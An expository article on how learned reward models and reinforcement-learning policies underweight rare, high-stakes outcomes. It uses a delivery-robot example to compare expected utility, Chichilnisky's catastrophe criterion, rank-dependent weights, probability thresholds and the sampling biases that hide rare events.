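# Rare events in learned utility functions and decision policies

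## Rare events and how a learned agent values them

Some machines learn from data both how good different outcomes are and what to do about them. A delivery robot may learn its routes by trial and error, and a chatbot may learn from people's ratings which answers to give. Rare outcomes appear seldom or never in such data, so the machine can easily give them the wrong weight, usually too little. This is often harmless because many rare outcomes are also minor, but it does harm when a rare outcome is large enough to decide whether an action is worth taking. The study of rare events in learned utility functions and decision policies concerns how much weight such an outcome should get, where in the learning process the weight goes wrong, and what engineers can do about it.

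Suppose a delivery robot has two routes to the same door. The normal route always pays 0. The shortcut pays +1 with probability 0.999, for the time saved, and −5,000 with probability 0.001, for a serious accident. The units are arbitrary; only the proportions matter. The expected value of a route is the average of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, and for the shortcut it comes to

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times (-5{,}000) = 0.999 - 5 = -4.001.$$

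So the shortcut loses about four points per run on average, and the robot should take the normal route. That loss comes entirely from the bad outcome that occurs in 1 run in 1,000. In the other 999 runs, the shortcut does better than the normal route. Its most common payoff and its median payoff are both +1, and anyone who watched fifty runs would most likely see it win every time.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) uses a speeding car as its motivating example. Driving faster earns more reward on nearly every trip because the car arrives sooner, but once in a while the road is slippery and the speed causes a catastrophe.

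### From outcomes to actions

When the payoffs measure how good the outcomes are, rather than money or minutes, decision theorists call them utilities, and they call the scale that assigns them a utility function. The average weighted by probability is then the expected utility,

$$EU = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i),$$

where the $x_i$ are the possible outcomes, $p_i$ their probabilities and $u(x_i)$ their utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists three components of the theory: a utility function, a probability function, and a norm for combining them, namely that an act is worth its expected utility. Philosophers dispute the norm, but the figure of −4.001 presupposes it, and so does most of machine learning.

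The sizes of the utilities matter here as well as their order. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If getting wet has utility 0, staying dry with an umbrella 5, and staying dry without one 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home is now better, by 4.4 to 4. Similarly, a learned scale that assigns the robot's accident a utility of −500 still ranks it last, but gives the shortcut an expected utility of +0.499, which can lead the robot to take the wrong route.

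How would a robot come by such a scale, and by a rule for using it? The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent (the thing that chooses) tries actions and receives a number, the reward, in return. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains the loop with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many episodes it shifts towards whatever brought more reward, until it heats the room when the room is cold. The rule that leads from states to actions is the policy. In present systems it is usually a neural network, and it yields a probability for each action rather than one fixed choice. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the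 highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

which is the sum of the rewards $r_t$ over time, averaged over everything that might happen under the policy. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Expected return is the same as expected utility under Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis", which says that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) sets out to justify this hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) connects reward to utility by treating the reward for each step as the change in utility that the step brings about. Without discounting, the changes over a whole history add up to the utility of that history, plus or minus a constant.

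For the thermostat, an engineer can simply write the reward down. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate way of driving, so engineers train a separate network, the reward model, on human judgements, most often comparisons between two outputs, and use its score in place of the reward. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) puts it, the true reward function is unknown in this setting, and the learning of the reward runs separately from the learning of the policy. A reward model is thus a learned utility function, and it can be wrong. (Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or code, developers can reward a correct result directly, which Lambert treats under the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

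A reward reflects only what has just happened, but a sensible choice depends on everything that is likely to follow, so the agent also learns values. Frank's (2009) master's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, defines the value of a state as the total return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. The value function gives this value for every state. The Q-value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards.

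The robot's reward model scores the outcome of each run. If it has learned well, it gives +1 for a quick delivery and −5,000 for an accident. The value function averages these scores over the runs in the training data to estimate the value of the shortcut, which should be −4.001. Policy training then makes the robot more likely to choose the route with the higher estimated value.

This description deliberately omits the 0.001. Some methods learn a model of the environment, including its transition probabilities, while others, as the same survey explains, search for a good policy directly. In a system that learns a policy directly, the chance of an accident affects the learned values only through how often accidents occur in training. If they occur too rarely, the value of the shortcut comes out too high, and engineers have no stored probability to inspect and correct.

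### When a low-probability event matters

A robot might meet a brass band on the shortcut once in 1,000 runs, wait three seconds and drive on. The band is as improbable as the accident, and nobody needs a theory of it. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, build this into their definition. In their model the environment behaves normally most of the time, and with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it forces the agent into one of a set of unusual states:

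$$p(s' \mid s, a) = (1-\varepsilon)\, f(s' \mid s, a) + \varepsilon\, g(s' \mid s).$$

Here $f$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ in normal operation, and $g$ gives it when something unusual happens. Each policy then has two value functions, the true one and one that leaves out the unusual states. Entering those states counts as a rare event only if the two functions differ greatly in at least one state. Frank and colleagues note that this definition differs from the one simulation specialists use, because under it a low probability alone isn't enough.

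The effect can be large. In one set of test environments, the unusual state has a probability of 0.001 per step, the same as the robot's accident, and reaching it gives a reward of about 10,000. That adds an average of 10 to each step, compared with roughly 1 from an ordinary transition. Another example is a telecommunications network linking ten cities, where each link has a 1 in 1,460 chance of failing on any given day, or about once in four years. If the agent has built the cheapest possible network, with a single path between any two cities, one failure cuts the network in two, and undelivered traffic brings heavy penalties. If the network has enough spare paths, equally frequent failures may hardly affect its value. So whether something is a rare event in this sense depends on the policy as well as the world.

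Frank and colleagues' definition doesn't quite fit the delivery robot, because they study events that can happen regardless of the agent's current action, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over, whereas the delivery robot has its accident because it took the shortcut. A later restatement in *FIRE* (2022), a framework for moving services between edge-computing servers that may fail, comes closer. It requires the rare events to contribute sizeably to the Q-value of at least one state-action pair.

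For an agent that has to choose, a stricter definition is that a rare event is an outcome of low probability that is large enough to change which action is best. An accident with a loss of only 500 lowers the value of the shortcut from 1 to 0.499, but the robot should still take the shortcut, so an agent that ignored the accident would choose correctly. At a probability of 0.001, the shortcut stops being the better choice when the loss reaches 999. With the loss fixed at 5,000, this happens at a probability of 1 in 5,001. The robot therefore has to distinguish a chance of one in a thousand from a chance of one in five thousand, although both look like "almost never" after a few dozen runs.

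### Thin data, missing data and rare gains

A data set may contain only a few examples of an event. Ten thousand runs of the shortcut would contain about ten accidents, and all the evidence against the shortcut would come from those ten runs. The difficulty grows towards the extreme end, or tail, of the distribution of outcomes. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, point out that the more extreme the risk, the fewer observations there are for estimating it. The worst 1% of 10,000 runs is 100 runs, and the worst 0.1% is ten. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) finds that a learner can still predict rare events from records much shorter than the typical wait for one, at least with some methods and on some problems.

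Giving accidents more weight doesn't help when the data set contains none. They may be missing by chance, since a log of a few hundred runs can easily contain only quick deliveries. Or the training environment may have been unable to produce them, as when a simulator has no ice. Even the method of Frank and colleagues, which makes rare events more frequent in a simulator, works only for events that someone built into it.

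Rare events can also be good. In the reverse of the example, a route yields −1 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and +5,000 in the remaining one. Its expected value is +4.001, but an agent that has never seen the large reward will avoid it. This mistake is harder to correct than overlooking a rare loss, because the agent stops trying the route and so collects no more data about it. An agent that overlooks a rare loss keeps taking the shortcut until it eventually loses 5,000 and discovers the mistake.

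Rare gains also matter when a system generates text or code and the user keeps the best of several attempts. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, observe that two policies can have the same average reward but very different chances of an exceptionally good attempt. Suppose one policy always scores 0.1, while another scores 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so both average 0.1. If a user draws ten attempts and keeps the best, the first policy still yields 0.1, while the second yields about 0.65 on average.

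Rare events are different from sparse reward, though the two are easy to confuse. Reward is sparse when feedback of any kind is infrequent, as when an agent in a maze receives nothing until it finds the exit. The robot on the shortcut gets a reward after every run, but that reward is nearly always a misleading +1. Sparse reward tends to become apparent early because the agent fails to improve, whereas the robot steadily improves at the wrong thing. Some problems have both features. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) study an agent that looks for a partner to cooperate with when most candidates have no interest, so each episode holds at most one positive reward. The rare event is also the only feedback, and they find that training methods that adjust the policy in small steps toward more reward have little to learn from.

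### Probability, severity and weight

An agent that takes the shortcut may have misjudged how likely the accident is or how bad it would be, or it may have given the product of the two the wrong influence on its choice. This influence is called the decision weight, and it equals 1 for an agent that follows expected utility exactly. The three errors correspond to the three components of expected utility theory, and each can occur without the others. The table shows how each error affects the robot's valuation.

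| Error | Probability | Severity | Weight | Value of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | −5,000 | 1 | −4.001 |
| Probability ten times too low | 0.0001 | −5,000 | 1 | +0.500 |
| Severity ten times too small | 0.001 | −500 | 1 | +0.499 |
| Weight ten times too low | 0.001 | −5,000 | 0.1 | +0.499 |
| All three too small by half | 0.0005 | −2,500 | 0.5 | +0.375 |

The three tenfold errors give practically the same value and the same behaviour, so nobody could tell from the robot's choices which error it had made. The last row is perhaps more worrying, because halving all three quantities makes the shortcut's value positive, although halving any one or two leaves it negative. Errors can also cancel. A robot that overestimates the likelihood of accidents tenfold and underestimates their severity tenfold values the shortcut at −4.01 and behaves well, but correcting only one of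 these errors can make it behave badly.

A wrong or unusual weight is the hardest of the three to picture because it involves no mistake about the world. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, give an insurance example. A person faces a 1% risk of losing 1,000 and can avoid it for a premium of 15. The expected loss is only 10, yet cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, predicts that most people will pay the premium. They may judge the probability and size of the loss correctly and still give it more weight than its probability warrants. In a machine, the training objective can also give rare events an unusual weight. For example, an objective based on the median payoff would give the robot's accident no weight.

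Lee and colleagues mainly study people who misjudge both probability and severity. They define a kind of black swan, a rare event with very high stakes, that can occur even in a world that never changes. In their definition, someone believes the event is impossible when it has a small positive probability, and also underestimates the severity of its consequences. They prove that as experience accumulates, the estimated value of a policy converges to its value in the world as misperceived, and that under certain conditions the gap between that value and the true one never closes. If the robot's reward model scores accidents at −500, another million runs will bring the estimated value of the shortcut closer to +0.499, even if accidents are actually worse than that score implies.

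## What weight a rare outcome should receive

An agent that knows exactly how likely an accident is and how bad it would be must still decide how much weight to give it. Decision theorists usually define an outcome's decision weight as the number that multiplies its utility. Under expected utility, the standard approach, the weight equals the outcome's probability, which is 0.001 for the robot's accident. Rival standards set the weight at zero, twice the probability, or eight times the probability, and one of them adds a separate term for catastrophes.

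### Expected utility and continuity

Expected utility owes much of its authority to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The condition that bears on rare events is continuity. Suppose outcome $A$ is better than $B$, and $B$ is better than $C$. Then there must be some probability $p$, strictly between 0 and 1, for which

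$$pA + (1-p)C \succ B,$$

and another probability $q$ for which $B$ is better than $qA + (1-q)C$. Let $A$ be the quick delivery, $B$ the normal route and $C$ the accident. Continuity then means that some chance of an accident is small enough to accept for the sake of a quick delivery. With the robot's utilities, that is any chance below 1 in 5,001.

This seems harmless for a robot, but less so when $C$ is death and $A$ is a penny. In *The topology of fear*, Chichilnisky (2009) recounts an example from Kenneth Arrow, who used a closely related condition called monotone continuity. Under this condition, an agent who prefers one cent to nothing must also prefer one cent plus a small enough probability of death to nothing. Arrow conceded that this may sound outrageous, but it seems less so given that people walk to the shops although a car might kill them on the way. In a *Summary* of a paper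 on tiny probabilities, Francis remarks that it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper instead.

A better-known objection comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In a version with dollar amounts, people choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 0.33, $2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing with probability 0.01. They also choose between a 0.33 chance of $2,500 and a 0.34 chance of $2,400. At least 65% of subjects took the certain $2,400 in one choice and the 0.33 chance of $2,500 in the other. Under expected utility, taking the certain money implies

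$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

and preferring the 0.33 chance of $2,500 implies the reverse. So no utility function fits both choices. These people seem to give a 1% chance of ending up with nothing more than 1% of the weight when they could have had a sure thing. A defender of expected utility can reply that they are making a mistake, and the experiment alone can't settle that.

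### In what sense expected utility is insensitive

A more radical complaint is that expected utility neglects rare events altogether. Chichilnisky (2000), in *An axiomatic approach to choice under uncertainty with catastrophic risks*, gives the complaint a precise form. Let $W$ be a rule that scores lotteries, where a lottery assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The rule is insensitive to small-probability events if, for every pair of lotteries $x$ and $y$, there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that

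$$W(x) > W(y) \iff W(x') > W(y')$$

whenever $x'$ and $y'$ differ from $x$ and $y$ only on an event with probability below $\varepsilon$. In other words, someone could rewrite what happens in that event in any way at all and the ranking would stay the same.

Her proof that expected utility has this property is short. Suppose no utility is larger than $K$ in absolute value, and the expected utilities of $x$ and $y$ differ by $\delta$. Changing a lottery's outcomes on an event with probability below $\varepsilon$ changes its expected utility by at most $2K\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon = \delta/(6K)$, each lottery's expected utility changes by at most $\delta/3$, so changing both lotteries can't reverse their ranking.

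The proof is correct, but "insensitive" is a misleading name for what it establishes. The expected utilities of the robot's two routes differ by 4.001, and if $K$ is 5,000, the formula gives a threshold of about 1 in 7,500. An event less likely than that could not change the robot's choice. But the accident is also rare, with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and it is the only reason the shortcut has the lower expected utility. Including the accident in the calculation lowers the shortcut's score from about +1 to −4.001.

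The threshold in the definition depends on the pair of lotteries, so there is no single probability below which events never affect an expected-utility ranking. An accident with a probability of one in a million and a loss of 5,000 lowers a route's value by 0.005, which outweighs an advantage of 0.001 that the route might otherwise have. The threshold also depends on $K$. If losses have no upper limit, then for any probability, however small, some loss is large enough to reverse the ranking, and the lemma no longer holds. Chichilnisky assumes a limit to avoid the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a game has an infinite expected payoff although people will pay only a finite sum to play it.

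She also draws a stronger conclusion, that cost-benefit analysis based on expected utility underestimates small-probability events, but this doesn't follow from the lemma. A weight equal to the probability is too low only if the right weight is higher, and her evidence for this is mostly about how people behave. In *Catastrophic risks*, for example, Chichilnisky (2009) uses brain imaging to argue that fear produces extreme, all-or-nothing responses instead of averages. Even if it does, that doesn't show that frightened people choose well.

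Some of her other examples concern how severe an outcome is rather than how much weight it should receive. She points out that if all irrigation water in the United States and the country's entire agricultural produce disappeared, gross domestic product would fall by at most 2.5%. This is a good reason to measure such a disaster by something other than gross domestic product, but not to change how a decision rule treats probabilities. Expected utility can also seem to give catastrophes too little weight when their probabilities are poorly estimated. Weitzman, an economist who modelled climate catastrophes, argues that the probabilities one should assign to them tend to be fat-tailed, meaning that they fall off slowly as the outcomes become more extreme. Catastrophes can then have a very large influence on an ordinary expected utility.

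### The extra term for catastrophes

Chichilnisky replaces the classic axioms with three requirements. The rule must be linear and continuous in the utilities, where two lotteries count as close only if their utilities are close in practically every state. It must be sensitive to rare events in the sense above. It must also be sensitive to frequent events, which rules out looking only at catastrophes. In *The topology of fear* she proves that requiring sensitivity to rare events is exactly the negation of Arrow's monotone continuity. An agent who is sensitive to rare events therefore faces at least some choices in which no probability of the catastrophe is low enough to ignore.

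Every rule that meets the three requirements has the form

$$W(x) = \lambda \int u(x(s))\, d\mu(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\Phi(u(x)), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

The integral is an ordinary expected utility, with $\mu$ as the probability measure. The other term, $\Phi$, is a purely finitely additive measure. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means that if an event consists of infinitely many separate pieces that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, its probability is the sum of theirs. A finitely additive measure only has to obey this rule for a finite number of pieces. For example, suppose the states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and let $\Phi$ be the value that the utility approaches as the number grows. Then every finite collection of states has weight zero, but all the states together have weight one.

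This changes nothing for the delivery robot if the robot distinguishes only a finite number of states. On a finite set every finitely additive measure is also countably additive, so a purely finitely additive one can only be zero. The shortcut has two outcomes, so the theory ranks it as expected utility does. Chichilnisky also has a corollary that her theory agrees with expected utility if the probabilities of all events stay above some minimum. Her treatment of the Allais paradox has the same problem. She resolves the paradox by giving extra weight to the 0.01 chance of winning nothing, but $\Phi$ contributes nothing to the value of a gamble with three outcomes.

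An engineer could try to get around this by splitting the robot's possible runs into infinitely many numbered states. The result then depends on the numbering. If the accidents all fall among the first million states, $\Phi$ ignores them. If instead every state beyond the first million is an accident, $\Phi$ gives them its entire weight, and with $\lambda = 0.99$ the shortcut scores

$$0.99 \times (-4.001) + 0.01 \times (-5{,}000) \approx -54.$$

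The accident is equally probable and equally severe in both cases. This is probably the criterion's worst problem as a standard for rare events, because "rare" ends up meaning "far out in the list of states".

$\Phi$ is also difficult to apply in practice. Many sequences of utilities never settle towards a limit, and extending $\Phi$ to cover them requires the axiom of choice, which guarantees that an extension exists but gives no way to construct it. In *Catastrophic Risk, Rare Events, and Black Swans*, Hammond (2015) sees it as a drawback of Chichilnisky's approach that its probabilities are only finitely additive. He explores infinitesimal probabilities instead, which are positive but smaller than any positive real number. In his version, the agent compares ordinary expected utilities and uses the infinitesimal terms only to break ties. Events with infinitesimal probability can therefore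 still affect a decision, but much less than Chichilnisky wants. The robot's accident has an ordinary probability, so the shortcut still scores −4.001.

Chichilnisky's everyday illustrations are easier to follow than the theorem, and at least one of them doesn't need it. An electricity company wants to maximize its expected throughput $T$ and also to minimize the probability of a blackout $B$. If it does this by subtracting a fixed penalty $c$ times the probability of a blackout, its criterion is

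$$\mathbb{E}[T] - c\,P(B) = \mathbb{E}[T - c\,\mathbf{1}_B],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_B$ is 1 in a blackout and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary expected utility in which a blackout costs $c$.

### A limit on the worst outcome

Chichilnisky and Eisenberger (2010) offer a more usable reading in *Asteroids*, where they report that maximizing the new criterion is equivalent to maximizing an ordinary expected utility subject to a limit on the loss in a catastrophe. In *Avoiding Extinction*, Chichilnisky (2009) argues for the equivalence in a setting where generations replace states and the distant future replaces the catastrophe. There, maximizing discounted utility while keeping long-run utility at or above a floor $K$ is equivalent to maximizing discounted utility plus long-run utility weighted by $\theta$, with no floor. On the best path, long-run utility just meets the floor, and $\theta$ is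 the floor's shadow price, meaning the discounted utility society would gain if the floor were slightly lower. She identifies $\theta$ with the marginal value of a resource at the point of extinction.

For the robot, a maximum permitted loss of 1,000 rules out the shortcut. A maximum of 10,000 permits it, but the robot then rejects it based on its expected utility of −4.001. Unlike the abstract term, a limit on the worst outcome has an effect when there are only two outcomes. But the limit doesn't account for probability, so a maximum of 1,000 would still rule out the shortcut if the accident happened once in a billion runs. If the normal route also had a one-in-a-billion chance of the same accident, the robot would have no permitted route. The equivalence also makes the weight depend on the limit and the available options, so it can't be used to decide how strict an agent should be.

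The asteroid calculation shows how much the result depends on the choice of weight. Chichilnisky and Eisenberger consider an impact that happens once in 100 million years and destroys $120 trillion of value every year afterwards. Its expected discounted cost is about $500 million at a discount rate of 3% and about $4 million at 10%, which they find absurdly low for human extinction. They therefore add a $600 trillion cost of extinction, weighted by 1 in 100,000, and get $6 billion. They admit that the weight is "somewhat subjective". A weight of one half would give $300 trillion, and they concede that spending that much would leave nothing for anything else.

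They recommend spending about a tenth as much on asteroids as on global warming. However, at the same 3% rate, their cost for global warming is about $66 trillion, roughly 11,000 times the $6 billion for asteroids. A ratio of one to ten would require a weight of about 1 in 100, a thousand times the weight they chose.

### Weights that depend on rank

Another family of rules gives extra weight to bad outcomes without a separate term for catastrophes. In rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and on where it stands in the order from worst to best. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a version of this as rational under the name of risk-weighted expected utility. With the outcomes in order from the worst, $x_1$, to the best, $x_n$, a gamble $X$ scores

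$$REU(X) = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(X \ge x_i)\big)\,\big[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big].$$

The agent starts from the worst it can get and adds each possible improvement, scaled by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well. If $r(p) = p$, this is expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, the agent is cautious, and the shortcut scores

$$-5{,}000 + 0.999^2 \times 5{,}001 \approx -9.0.$$

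With this $r$, the score is the expected result of the worse of two independent runs, because the chance that both do at least as well as any given level is the square of the chance for one run. The accident's decision weight is therefore the chance of at least one accident in two runs, 0.001999, which is almost twice the chance of an accident in one run.

If the accident caused a loss of 500, the risk would be acceptable under expected utility, with a score of +0.499, but the cautious agent would narrowly refuse it. Conditional value at risk, which averages only over a stated worst fraction of cases, is a harsher rule in the same family. Rules of this kind can also accommodate the Allais choices. If utility equals dollars and $r(p) = p^{1.3}$, the certain $2,400 beats the three-outcome gamble by about 2,400 to 2,393, and the 0.33 chance of $2,500 beats the 0.34 chance of $2,400 by about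 592 to 590.

The same caution gives rare gains almost no weight. In the reversed example, a route yields +5,000 once in 1,000 runs and −1 otherwise. The gain has a weight of 0.001 squared, or one in a million, so the route scores about −0.995 although its expected utility is +4.001.

A harder problem is that the agent's choice can change with how the same runs are grouped. Suppose the accident carries a penalty of 600. With $r(p) = p^2$, a single run of the shortcut then scores about −0.2, so the cautious agent refuses it every time. If the agent is instead offered 1,000 runs as one package, with the payoffs added together, the package scores about +84 because good and bad luck partly cancel, and the agent accepts. Buchak's defenders can answer that an agent should judge the whole series of choices it expects to face. The robot would then need to know how many deliveries it will make before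 it could choose a route.

Prospect theory uses decision weights too, but for a different purpose. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built it to describe the choices that people make. Their 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, has the weighting function

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}},$$

and from experiments they estimated $\gamma$ at about 0.69 for losses. A loss with a probability of 0.001 then has a weight of about 0.0084, more than eight times its probability. If one takes the robot's payoffs as utilities and uses their estimate of 0.61 for gains, the shortcut scores about −41. This predicts that a person who read the odds on a card would refuse. It doesn't show that eight times is the right factor, any more than the popularity of lottery tickets shows that they are good value. And people who learn the odds from experience often give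 rare events too little weight, so there isn't even one human pattern to copy.

### Tiny probabilities of vast outcomes

Chichilnisky worries that expected utility gives too little weight to rare events, while many philosophers worry that it gives them so much weight that they determine every decision. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, a name that *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* traces to a 2007 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Bostrom's version (*Pascal's mugging*, 2009), a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him a much larger repayment the next day. Pascal's utility grows in proportion to the number of happy days he lives, without any upper limit. If he thinks the chance that the mugger can deliver is one in $10^{16}$, a promise of $10^{18}$ happy days is worth 100 happy days in expectation, which he values more than his wallet.

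One reply to the mugger is that bigger promises are less believable, but this protects Pascal in general only if his confidence falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, which expected utility theory does not guarantee. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that Bostrom's Pascal makes this reply, giving the mugger perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of returning ten times the wallet's contents and a much lower chance of returning 20,000 livres. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* presents a version without a suspicious stranger, built on plausible facts about the long-term future, in which buying someone a pint has an almost infinitesimal chance of affecting the fate of humanity.

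An upper limit on utility fully protects Pascal from the mugger. If no outcome is worth more to him than a million happy days, a chance of one in $10^{16}$ can never be worth more than a ten-billionth of a happy day. Chichilnisky criticizes expected utility for this same insensitivity to rare outcomes, so both that criticism and the mugger's threat depend on whether utility has a limit.

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that it is uncomfortable either to accept or to refuse gambles with tiny chances of enormous payoffs. They start with one good year of life for certain, followed by a series of gambles, each with a probability 1% lower than the one before and a payoff ten times larger. Each step looks like an improvement. After 1,000 steps the gamble offers a chance of about 1 in 23,000 of $10^{1000}$ good years, and further steps make the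 chance arbitrarily small. Someone who accepts every step, and also accepts that "better than" is transitive, must give up the certain year for a gamble that almost certainly pays nothing. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this consequence reckless. Under a timid theory, some step is not an improvement, so an agent may pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny transitivity. Expected utility is reckless if utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

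Some philosophers accept the reckless conclusion, a view usually called fanaticism. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) defines it as the view that however bad an outcome is, some tiny chance of a great enough disaster is worse, and that the same goes for good outcomes. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism with what he calls the Indology argument. Suppose the value of the world includes the lives of people in the ancient Indus Valley, about whom historians know little. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to judge a long-shot gamble worse than a sure thing now, even though he knows he would judge it better whatever he learned about those people, which seems perverse.

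The fanatic also has a similar problem. Every result of the St. Petersburg game is finite, so an agent with unlimited utility would rather pay a fee and play again than keep whatever he has won. He knows this before he plays but still prefers the game to any finite prize. Appeals to what a better-informed self would choose therefore don't clearly favour either side. This dispute doesn't affect the case against the shortcut, whose worst outcome is a loss of 5,000. Expected utility rejects the shortcut whether or not larger losses are possible elsewhere.

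### Ignoring small probabilities

A blunter defence against the mugger is to set a threshold, treat any probability below it as zero, and maximize expected utility over what remains. The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth century, when the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of 1 in 10,000, roughly his estimate of the chance that a healthy 56-year-old man would die within a day. More recently, the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended such a rule, with the threshold left to personal judgement. Discounting small probabilities protects an agent from Pascal's mugging, according to a summary of Petra Kosonen's work on the value of the far future, but Kosonen argues that it doesn't undermine the case for giving the far future great importance.

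With Buffon's threshold, the robot's accident still counts. With a threshold of 1 in 500, it doesn't. The robot then treats the shortcut as a certain +1 and takes it every time, but over 1,000 runs the chance of at least one accident is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

If the robot treated all 1,000 runs as one decision, that 63% risk would be far above its threshold and it would take the normal route. The rule therefore forbids the whole plan even though it permits every step. Applying the threshold to a robot's total risk over its working life doesn't fully solve this, because 1,000 robots that each make one run also have a 63% chance of an accident between them, even though no single robot faces a risk above 1 in 1,000.

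Whether a threshold excludes an outcome also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Buffon's rule takes account of an accident with a probability of 1 in 1,000. But if we divide the accident into twenty kinds of collision, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, the same rule ignores all of them. Adding up the probabilities of all the worst outcomes and comparing the total with the threshold can fix this, but it doesn't solve the problem with repeated runs.

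Expected utility avoids both problems as long as utilities add up across runs. The shortcut's expected utility is −4.001 for one run and −4,001 for 1,000 runs, however the accident is described. Over a long series of independent runs, the average payoff tends towards the expected value, so a robot that keeps taking the shortcut can expect to lose about four points per run. This is a strong reason to set the weight equal to the probability when a decision recurs thousands of times, but a weaker one for an asteroid impact, because the first impact could end the series.

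## Why experience under-represents rare events

Under expected utility, the robot's accident should get a weight of 0.001, but nobody gives the robot that number. It has only a record of its past runs, so the weight it can give the accident is the share of those runs that ended in an accident. After a few hundred runs, that share is usually zero.

### The chance of seeing nothing

If an event has probability $p$ on each run and the runs are independent, the chance that it never happens in $n$ runs is

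$$(1-p)^n.$$

If an accident happens on average once in a thousand runs, the chance that a robot has not yet had one is 61% after 500 runs, 37% after 1,000 and 5% after 3,000. More than a third of robots would therefore complete a thousand runs without an accident.

Suppose each robot values the shortcut by averaging its payoffs. With $k$ accidents in $n$ runs, the average is

$$1 - 5{,}001 \times \frac{k}{n}.$$

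This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible outcomes of $n$ runs is exactly the true value, −4.001, for any $n$. But each robot has only one record. After 500 runs, 61% of robots have had no accident and value the shortcut at +1. Another 30% have had one accident and value it at −9.0, and the remaining 9% have had at least two and value it at −19.0 or lower. No robot's estimate is −4.001, because that would require half an accident. Most robots therefore overestimate the shortcut's value by about 5, and the rest underestimate it by at least that much.

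Shorter records are more lopsided, as the table shows.

| Runs | Robots with no accident | Estimate with no accident | Estimate with one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | +1 | −99.0 |
| 500 | 61% | +1 | −9.0 |
| 1,000 | 37% | +1 | −4.0 |
| 3,000 | 5% | +1 | −0.7 |

In every row, a single accident makes the estimate negative and sends the robot back to the normal route, so the share of robots with no accident is also the share that choose wrongly.

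The robots' errors cancel out when someone averages their estimates, but not when each robot acts on its own estimate. If 1,000 robots with 500 runs each pool their logs, they have 500,000 runs with about 500 accidents. The pooled estimate will almost certainly lie within a point of −4, so all of them take the normal route. If each robot uses only its own log, about 606 of them take the shortcut.

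### The hot stove effect

So far the number of runs has been fixed in advance. An agent that chooses its own actions also determines how much data it collects about each of them, which introduces a second distortion. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits down on a hot stove lid and afterwards won't sit on any stove lid, even a cold one. They argue that learners repeat whatever has gone well, and so stop gathering information about anything that went badly at first, including things that were merely unlucky. They offer this as an explanation for why people and organizations often seem averse to risk and change, which observers tend to attribute to character or culture.

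*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a mechanism by which a learner corrects overestimates but not underestimates. A learner that overestimates an option keeps choosing it, and the results lower the estimate. But it avoids an option it underestimates, so it gets no new results that could raise that estimate.

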